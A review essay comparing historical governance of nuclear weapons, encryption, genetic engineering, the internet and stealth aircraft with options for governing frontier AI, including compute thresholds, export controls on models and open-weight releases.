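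Another theme is that governance needs a lasting consensus on norms, meaning shared expectations about how people should develop and use a technology. The encryption controls had broad acceptance while the NSA was consulting academics, and lost it later. The direction of cause is unclear, though. Biologists gave up little by pausing some experiments in 1974, and software firms lost little to export controls before the web existed. People may have agreed because restraint required little sacrifice, and stopped agreeing when it required more. If so, talks alone would not have saved the encryption policy, and they might not sustain an agreement on AI once large profits are at stake.

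The remaining theme is that governments and private organisations have to work together on any very important technology. This is surely true, but it covers arrangements as different as the NSF's funding of networks and the National Academies' work with biologists, so it gives officials little help in choosing one. The table has no row for partnership or consensus, so someone who matched AI to a column by the table alone would leave out the theme that Vermeer puts first.

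### Which kind of AI suits which model

Vermeer's recommendations depend on how AI develops. If AI poses serious risks of broad harm, requires large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, he suggests an international structure like the one for nuclear technology. An "IAEA for AI" would also have to assure other countries that they could share the benefits without building their own research infrastructure. If AI poses minimal risks, he suggests the internet model, in which governments fund promising work that lacks commercial backing, protect privacy and other public interests, and otherwise leave standards to private bodies.

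For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, he suggests something like the governance of genetic engineering. Trusted bodies such as the National Academies or the US standards institute would help researchers agree on guidelines, perhaps with an international organisation modelled on the World Health Organization. He warns against aggressive controls like those governments tried on encryption, because they could set national security against economic strength. He also doubts that a research pause would succeed without agreement on the risks. The pause proposed in a 2023 letter failed at once, and even many signatories ignored it.

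The table does not support Vermeer's advice to follow the genetic engineering model for dangerous, accessible AI. Such AI would be risky, dual use and cheap to develop, and it might have no controllable physical assets. Those are the traits the table lists for encryption, and only two of the four match genetic engineering. He chose that model because the encryption controls went badly, but none of his four cases shows that guidelines among scientists would restrain a technology that anyone can copy. The closest evidence is the agreement that followed the 1979 talks, but that agreement did not last.

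The conditions for the nuclear model are also broader than they appear. Vermeer notes in a footnote that they could describe automated vehicles. Because the table records risk only as yes or no, a car crash and a nuclear war get the same entry, and the table cannot show how much control each danger justifies.

### The cost of competing at the frontier

Vermeer wrote before governments had tried to restrict an AI model directly, but events in 2026 make it possible to apply his method to frontier AI. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models over their cyber capabilities, evidently treating frontier AI as both risky and dual use. If it is both, it matches nuclear technology and encryption in those rows, so the barriers to development and the physical assets determine which is the closer match.

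Spending figures make the barriers look high. According to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute here means the processing power that AI companies use for training, research and serving customers.

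Training a single model takes a surprisingly small part of this. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes the company as adding that many had used "considerably less". The figure came with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms but still described compute as an important foundation of AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

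An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might average 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or just under four months on 25,000 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. Anthropic's compute spending in one quarter would pay for roughly 70 such runs. Many companies and most states could afford one, but a hobbyist could not.

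But besides completing a training run, a competitor would need to know the methods, and finding new ones takes a lot of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. On those assumptions, halving a company's research compute without changing its labour would slow its software progress by about 27 per cent. The exponents are uncertain, but the model gives a reason to think that leading the field will stay expensive even if individual training runs become cheap.

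A follower that learns the methods may still need a large computing cluster to benefit from them. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. The entry for frontier AI therefore looks most like the one Vermeer gives the internet, because barriers are high for a company that wants to lead but fall over time for one that wants to match last year's best models.

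### Chips and weights

A "yes" in the physical row is fairly well justified while a model is in training. The chips are specialised, few companies make the best ones, and 25,000 H100s with their cooling would draw roughly 35 megawatts, which is hard to hide completely. Officials could also require companies to record how they use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing work so that auditors can check how much goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic version could not withstand companies determined to cheat, and estimate that stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Such a scheme covers companies auditors already know about, much as the IAEA's routine inspections cover declared sites.

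Anthropic's disclosure makes undeclared projects a larger concern. backslashN called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute, since clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the most capable ones. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could reach the same level with a third of that. If those guesses are right, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, and monitoring clusters capable of that would still be worthwhile for now.

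According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending since June that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold it had earlier supported in California. He expected the change to bring more Claude models under regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* points out that developers can use little compute to change what a model can do after the initial training run, so a compute threshold can serve only as a first screen.

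After training, the most important asset is the file that holds the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. The PGP encryption program raised the same difficulty in the 1990s, because American export law could not recall copies that were already on computers abroad.

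How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. In late 2026 the gap was a matter of months. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity, which price partly explains, but few people would switch to models that were far behind. Guarding a leading model's weights therefore probably preserves a lead of months, while the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years.

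### Eighteen days of export controls

The closest thing to a direct test came on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company gave any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. This included foreigners who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

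The government had rarely if ever tried anything similar. In January 2025 it issued a rule that covered some unpublished model weights and broadly exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. Four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The government had also regularly used private letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using a model. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending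 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The order worked technically because Anthropic had kept the weights on servers it controlled, and customers only sent requests to them. Officials needed to reach only one company to stop access abruptly around the world, which they could not have done with PGP. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of controls that depend heavily on restricting software or model weights. His advice needs an exception for models that customers can use but cannot copy.

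The order's drawbacks did resemble those of the encryption controls. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser count this as a response to the order. The advertising may have been one, but Z.ai must have built the model earlier. They also argue that foreign customers learned from the episode not to depend on American AI, and that a ban on foreign nationals stops many of the laboratories' own engineers from doing their work. Both concerns are reasonable, though 18 days is too short to measure lost business, and Graylin and Rosenwasser were already arguing against such controls. They add that China's gap narrowed during three years of chip restrictions, but it might have narrowed faster without them.

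The courts could become another parallel. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech under the US Constitution. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The administration has also done little to build the consensus that Vermeer considers essential. In August 2026 it reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only. In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto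 AI*, 2026). The NSA won acceptance for its controls in 1979 by explaining them in public, and companies have less reason to accept unpublished rules.

With this evidence, the undecided rows have different entries for different models:

| Characteristic | Leading model on its developer's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| High barriers to compete in development | Yes for leaders, decreasing for followers | No for anyone who adapts a copy |
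| Controllable physical assets | Yes: specialised chips and known data centers | Few: copies are beyond recall, though large models need costly hardware to run |
| Closest history | Nuclear technology, with a much shorter lead | Encryption |

### Whether AI comes in separable types

Vermeer offers his models for different categories of AI, "provided that AI R&D can effectively be separated in this way". His method depends on that condition, but he does not examine it further. Some separation is clearly possible, since a spam filter does not need the same rules as a model that can break into computer networks, and regulators already treat AI in medical devices differently from AI in games. General models are harder to separate because the same weights can help one user find and repair a security flaw and help another exploit it.

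Nuclear inspectors can measure the difference between uranium for power stations and uranium for bombs. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. American officials tried to draw a similar line for encryption by key length, and for years they generally approved exports with keys of up to 40 bits. Faster computers made that encryption too weak to protect anyone, and in 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in under four hours. Training compute is the usual candidate for a line in AI, but it is also becoming outdated, because better algorithms are making models below the compute threshold strong enough to be dangerous.

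An AI model can also change type after a regulator has classified it. A developer can publish a model that refuses dangerous requests, and a user can then train it to stop refusing. A thief can copy the weights of a closed model, which makes it, for practical purposes, a published one. Either change makes a model that suited nuclear-style controls more like encryption, and nobody can reverse the change.

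Governments may do better to separate AI by stage than by type. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once they publish the weights. These chokepoints include access to training chips and the decision to publish. A government that wants to test a model for dangerous capabilities has to do so before that decision, while it still has only one owner to deal with.

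## Histories of a single episode: the Baruch Plan and stealth aircraft

Vermeer's table records that nuclear technology depended on physical assets that governments could control. Its format can't include an account of the months in 1946 when the United States officially proposed to put the most dangerous of those assets under an arm of the United Nations. A history of one episode can show who wanted such a proposal and why, which alternatives officials dropped, and when support began to fail. The order of events can change the explanation for a plan's failure. The Truman administration had lost most of its hope for the Baruch Plan by about the time its delegate presented it, whereas a scorecard would probably list the Soviet refusal as the reason the plan ended.

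The drawback of studying one episode in such detail is that there is only one outcome to explain. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) concede in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a single large shock could have changed how the episode ended. They therefore look for evidence in the many decisions along the way, such as how officials formed a belief or responded to a rival's offer.

Waqar Zaidi, a historian, and Allan Dafoe, who ran the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote a paper for the centre that covers the years 1944 to 1951. They worked mainly from other historians' books, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. They also thank Matheny, the client for the Belfer study, for conversations about the period.

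### From Bohr's warning to Baruch's plan

The idea of international control predates the first atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating, though he did not say how control would work. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years.

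Detailed plans came only after Hiroshima. In November 1945 Bush proposed a plan in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then accept UN inspectors while they gradually exchanged information on materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line but adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb gave him little leverage over Moscow. In December, Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy.

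Byrnes then set up a committee to write an American proposal, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. His deputy, Dean Acheson, led it with David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. A group of consultants under Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did most of the work. They finished in March 1946.

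The consultants believed inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw material for bombs and run every activity with a military use. States could still operate power stations and do peaceful research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would hold them all. The United States would hand over its bombs last. The report did not settle whether the authority would destroy or keep them.

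Much of this depended on a method called denaturing. Oppenheimer hoped that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make it useless for bombs but still good for power stations, so that states could safely hold it. The report admitted that a skilled team might reverse the process, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. It never worked as Oppenheimer hoped. Vermeer's scheme needs a similar line between safe and dangerous kinds of AI, and the episode shows the risk of basing a policy on a technical method that nobody has shown to work.

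Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and made several changes to it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered a few days later with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 1946 |
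|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | UN ownership of nuclear material and control of all dangerous activities | UN management of dangerous activities only, with licences or inspection for the rest | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Mining and refining | UN authority | Private industry | No UN ownership |
| American bombs | Handover at the end of a phased transfer | Handover late in the process, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destruction within three months of the treaty's start |
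| Violators | No fixed penalty | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

### Why the negotiations failed

Neither government could accept the other's plan. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before any system of control was working. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while American factories went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out at the time that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The plan asked them to disclose their progress and their uranium before the United States decided whether to continue.

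Baruch spent much of his effort arguing against the veto. Critics, including Acheson, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because a serious breach of an atomic treaty would break up the arrangement whatever the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December 1946 the UN commission approved his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, which was widely understood as a refusal.

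Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet plants, a dilemma that no negotiator could remove. International control might have been possible in a very different history, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equally strong. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their evidence is thinner for the Soviet half of this account than for the American half.

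The inspection dilemma is probably Zaidi and Dafoe's most useful finding for AI, because it does not depend on the personalities of Stalin or Baruch. An inspector who can tell what a data center is training may also learn trade secrets, or enough about the site to help an attacker. But if the plan was almost certain to fail, confusion in Washington cannot have been decisive, and there is less to learn from its failure. Their advice on secrecy, the public and experts is therefore about making policy well, and following it might still not produce an agreement.

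### Supporters, secrets and scientists

The most surprising part of the story is that governments discussed international control at all, since no other weapon of the 1940s attracted such intrusive proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a combination of fear of the bomb, a world war that had discredited ordinary politics, the founding of bodies such as the UN, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. But some of the most powerful supporters were officials who cared mainly about national power. They hoped to please voters, win a bureaucratic fight or make Moscow look unreasonable, and they dropped the idea once it required real concessions.

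Sincere supporters changed their positions too. In December 1944 Stimson wanted the Soviets to liberalise their government in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he was proposing a simple covenant under which they would build no bomb and the West would not use its own. He made this proposal just before he retired, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates look for officials who are about to leave office and are freer to be idealistic. They have very little evidence for this appealing idea. Their other example is Byrnes, whom they describe as demoted in December 1945, but he remained secretary of state until January 1947.

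The evidence on secrecy is much stronger. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said after the war that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they needed only four. Bush and Conant had been far closer, but security rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Groves was also counting on an Allied effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, which he kept secret, so few people could tell him why it might not work. Simple arithmetic might have raised doubts about his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that the Soviet economy's output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so the Soviets could have paid for a copy with roughly 7 per cent of one year's output.

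The armed forces also made plans without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had. In January 1946, military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they could use 196 bombs. At the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy gives power to those who hold the secrets and makes decisions worse, although secret talks can sometimes allow a friendly gesture that a hostile public would punish. The bomb estimates support the main point well. The US government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier AI models carries a similar risk, since few outsiders can check the judgments behind it.

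Public opinion first helped the case for international control and then hurt it. Pressure at home led Truman to commit the country to control in late 1945, before Byrnes could bargain for anything in return. Then in February 1946 the press reported a Soviet atomic spy ring, possibly after a leak from Groves, and support fell sharply. Polls suggest that many people had not thought the matter through. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent expected other countries to build one soon anyway. Two years later about 60 per cent believed that the Soviets were already making bombs in quantity, the opposite mistake from Groves's. Zaidi and Dafoe advise supporters of control to run publicity campaigns. The spy story shows that opponents can do the same, and that frightening news may change opinion faster than an explanation does.

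The scientists had knowledge that nobody else had and, for a while, the public admired them. The others who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report knew little about atomic energy until Oppenheimer taught them. But Oppenheimer made a poor impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. The spy scandal and Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared. They were also busy with a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, that fight took far more of their effort in 1946 than international control did.

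Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to study politics and find allies, even if that means doing a little less research. This is sensible advice, but political skill in Washington could not have changed Stalin's mind. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

A tenth lesson, missing from the list at the front of the paper, is that violent solutions can also gain support. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. But the country was tired of fighting, had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, and did not know where many of the targets were. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953 after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but this must be a mistake, because he had left office almost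 seven months earlier.

### How AI differs from the bomb of 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Some match the objections that Hatz later collected about AI's economic uses, the role of private companies and the difficulty of detection. The field of AI is also easier to enter, its dangers are harder to picture, and its accidents may be harder to prevent. A state that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being useful. There may also be no early disaster that shows the danger as clearly as Hiroshima did.

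Nearly all of these differences make an agreement on AI look harder. In other ways an agreement in 1946 looks harder, because the powers then had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers of their day had more in common. They also described AI as far more open than the Manhattan Project, which is no longer true of the leading companies' best models.

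### Ord on the race to build the bomb

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), also for the Centre for the Governance of AI, deals mostly with the years before Hiroshima. Ord asks how scientists and governments got from an idea to a working weapon, and how much the people involved could do about its dangers. Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all had atomic programs during the war, so he can compare five attempts at the same task.

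The comparison shows how much depended on political commitment. The United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of its program as in the first three, but the total of $1.83 billion equalled about nine days of American war spending. Small errors also mattered. German scientists mismeasured graphite and ruled it out for their reactors, so they relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Cost forecasts were poor. In 1941, British scientists estimated that a plant for uranium bombs would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

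Ord also describes an early attempt to assess a risk to everybody. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might conceivably set off a reaction in the whole atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not happen, but wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. American scientists later spent much longer calculating the power of a hydrogen bomb, but they misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the 1954 test was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

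Ord's main lesson for AI comes from espionage. The Soviets had a summary of the British program's findings by September 1941, about as early as the American scientists did, and by October 1945 they had a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord expects that even a company with security as tight as Los Alamos had would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He concludes that AI developers cannot leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals close behind them would leave no time for it.

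The Soviet case supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The ideas leaked quickly, but the American lead lasted because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. They did not test a bomb until August 1949, almost four years after they had that detailed description. Ord may still be right about AI, because stolen model weights, unlike stolen bomb designs, are a finished product.

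Ord warns against using this history as a map, because AI is not a weapon, the world is not in a total war, and chance had a large part in what happened. Another limit is that his paper and Zaidi and Dafoe's disagree about Bohr's influence on Roosevelt. Ord writes that Bohr won Roosevelt over to his plan, while Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr had little effect beyond making Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. The record supports Zaidi and Dafoe, because in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that officials should look into Bohr's activities.

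The two papers also disagree about the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the project. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was especially helpful to the Soviets, who printed 30,000 copies in Russian, while Ord thinks Soviet spies had already reported most of what it contained. Each paper relies on particular historians, and Ord's relies most on Richard Rhodes. An official who reads only one of the papers adopts a historian's judgment without learning that others dispute it.

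### How stealth aircraft came about

Zaidi, Dafoe and Ord study a technology that frightened its makers. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a history of stealth aircraft published by CSET, Westwick (2021) instead examines how the United States produced a successful military technology and how it might do so again. He directs a project on aerospace history in California and draws on his book on stealth. His brief also benefits from interviews and a close knowledge of the firms.

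By the early 1970s radar had given air defences a large advantage. Soviet-made systems had shot down many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. In 1974 DARPA and the US Air Force set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. Detection range varies with the fourth root of radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar, so engineers had to reduce the cross-section by a factor of 10,000.

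They could attempt this because several lines of research had matured. Materials that absorb radar helped somewhat, but the aircraft's shape mattered more. Since the 1950s the military had paid physicists to study how radar waves scatter from simple objects. Part of the theory came from openly published work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which American engineers read in an Air Force translation. By then computers could calculate the reflections from a whole aircraft and make the constant small corrections that kept an unstable one flying. Lockheed built the F-117 attack aircraft, and Northrop won the contract for the B-2 bomber in 1981. F-117s struck heavily defended targets in Iraq in 1991, and none was lost.

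The competition between Lockheed and Northrop gives Westwick something like a controlled comparison within a single case. Lockheed put its radar specialists in charge, over the objections of engineers who thought aerodynamics should come first, and won the contest that led to the F-117. Northrop compromised between the two groups and lost, but its curved designs later suited the B-2, which had to fly much farther. These outcomes support Westwick's view that competing teams can find different good answers, though they give no simple rule for which experts should lead.

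### Strategy and the shop floor

American officials saw stealth as a way to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. But according to Westwick, Soviet theorists were quicker to recognize its wider implications. They argued that combining radar-evading aircraft with precise weapons and good sensors would change how countries fought wars. American analysts learned from the Soviet reaction and began to ask whether accurate conventional weapons could replace many nuclear ones. Stealth had a stronger strategic effect than its designers had planned, partly because of what the Soviets believed about it.

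By the time a government commission endorsed the analysts' idea in 1988, the B-2 was well into production as a strategic bomber, and the armed forces remained committed to nuclear deterrence. Westwick calls this strategic inertia, meaning that a new technology may be ready before the institutions that would use it are willing to change their plans.

His most distinctive lesson is about manufacturing. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design group, said that the Soviets could not have copied an earlier spy plane even with its blueprints, because they did not know how to cut, shape and weld titanium. Stealth aircraft needed extremely precise surfaces, and some of their coatings behaved differently as temperature and humidity changed. Both firms kept designers and production workers in the same facility, so that a machinist could tell a designer when a part was impossible to make.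 On the B-2, secrecy rules hindered these conversations, and security added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost.

Little of this is specifically about AI. Westwick lists AI among several emerging technologies and says it relies less on precision manufacturing than some of the others. His shop-floor lesson therefore matters little for AI software, which anyone can copy perfectly, but far more for making the chips it runs on.

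Westwick also observes that AI, unlike stealth, has commercial uses and comes largely from firms with little military experience. Google, for instance, left a Pentagon AI project called Maven after thousands of employees protested. In 2021 he doubted that companies would pay for technologies decades from success, and he stressed that the military had funded early AI research. That history is still relevant to new fields, but frontier AI no longer needs the long-term government funding that stealth did.

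The lesson about unintended consequences probably applies best to AI. A government that wants to understand how its AI affects strategy should find out what its rivals think, and Westwick recommends translating foreign technical and military writing. This advice suits CSET, which published the paper and has its own program for translating Chinese documents, but the stealth case does support it. The case gives weaker support to the rest of the nine lessons as a recipe for success, because Westwick studied a program that worked, and failed programs may also have had long-term funding, competition and capable managers.

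### The argument against a nuclear framework for AI

By 2025, leaders of AI companies had often compared AI with nuclear technology. In response, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of CSET wrote *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers. Non-proliferation is the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Horowitz and Kahn object to using its institutions, above all the IAEA, as a model for AI.

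Horowitz and Kahn start from the premise that AI is broader in scope than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb dominates its politics. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses in almost every industry, and is not itself a weapon. They add that it was still uncertain whether AI would really help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. The breadth of AI is a good reason not to treat all of it like plutonium, but it is a weaker objection to strict rules, such as the American order of June 2026, for a few models that officials judge dangerous.

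The next premise is that AI has no excludable input, meaning no essential input that its holders can keep from others. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that a few firms dominate chip design and production. But smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly replace computing power. Trained models also spread easily because they are software.

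Horowitz and Kahn also hold that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because a state with one crude bomb is in a completely different position from a state with none. They think the value of AI grows gradually as performance improves, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could keep states from crossing. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might create such a threshold, but consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

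They argue from these premises that the nuclear system cannot work for AI. They describe it as essentially an export cartel, in which suppliers share nuclear material with some countries and deny it to others. A cartel fails if outsiders can get the goods elsewhere. Controls on chips may therefore delay the spread of AI but will not stop it, especially if freely available models are good enough for most military and commercial purposes. The small lead that the best models held over open-weight ones in late 2026 supports this last point.

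The histories of the bomb help to show why the premise about inputs is less secure than it looks. Uranium is not especially rare, and Ord notes that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control in the long run. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the Allies controlled 97 per cent of the world's output, yet the Soviets had a bomb within four years. Governments can more realistically watch the plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium, and advanced chips also come from specialised plants. The two cases differ in degree, though the difference may still be large because a smuggled chip is ready to use.

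The cartel description also leaves out much of what an "IAEA for AI" might do. An agency could check how known companies use their chips without preventing anyone else from buying them. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies and existing regulators, such as ICAO and the US Food and Drug Administration. Those may well be better models for most AI, but medicines and airliners are not general-purpose technologies either, and the article does not test these comparisons as it tests the nuclear one.

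### What a poor match can still teach

Hatz answers this kind of criticism by looking at how researchers use the nuclear comparison. The 43 works in her review fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, which Ord, Zaidi and Dafoe study. The second is international security, where one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts nuclear deterrence. States would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack the computing infrastructure needed for it. Work in the third area, international institutions and agreements, often discusses the IAEA, though much of it is critical. Work in the fourth, domestic safety, covers how reactor regulators set limits on risk, assign liability and learn from accidents. Hatz finds this work fairly optimistic.

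Her central claim is that much of this research does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being closely alike. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, help people describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. Failed policies provide warnings, and bold proposals from the past make it easier to discuss bold ones now.

The review's selection rules favour this conclusion to some extent. Hatz excluded works that discuss the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI. These rules are reasonable for a review of lessons, but they tend to exclude critics who think the comparison has little to offer. The 43 works can support Hatz's main argument, that the analogy has several uses, but they are poor evidence of how often it misleads people.

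Hatz disagrees less with Horowitz and Kahn about copying institutions than it first appears. Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and considers it useful to discover that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. By that standard, Horowitz and Kahn's criticism of the nuclear analogy counts as a successful use of it.

Her claim about warnings holds only if the cause of the failure is present in both cases, even if the technologies differ greatly. The Baruch Plan's failure is a reason to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead only if today's rivals would resent them for similar reasons. The inspection dilemma probably exists in both cases, but Baruch's vanity and Stalin's personal control of Soviet policy may have no counterpart today.

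Using history to widen the range of acceptable proposals requires the least similarity between past and present, but it also gives the least guidance. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviews, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies. But the period that produced that idea also produced respectable arguments for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already relies on the threat of sabotage. A precedent can get either kind of proposal considered, but officials need other evidence to decide whether it would work.

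## Comparisons of treaties and reporting systems by fixed questions

The Baruch Plan never became an institution, so an official can't learn from it how inspectors choose their sites or what treaty members do when one of them cheats. Some researchers have therefore studied agreements that came into force, asking the same few questions about each one. They compare treaties, international bodies and reporting systems, whereas Vermeer and the Belfer study compared technologies. These comparisons suit readers who have already decided that AI needs an agreement and want to know what to put in it.

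Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examine five arrangements:

- the IAEA
- the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons
- the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that agree which arms and dual-use goods to put under export controls
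- the Biological Weapons Convention

For each one they ask what it is for, what its core powers are, how its members make decisions, and what happened when a member seemed to be breaking the rules. Their answers for one nuclear and one biological arrangement look like this:

| Question | IAEA | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that states are not building weapons | Ban the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons |
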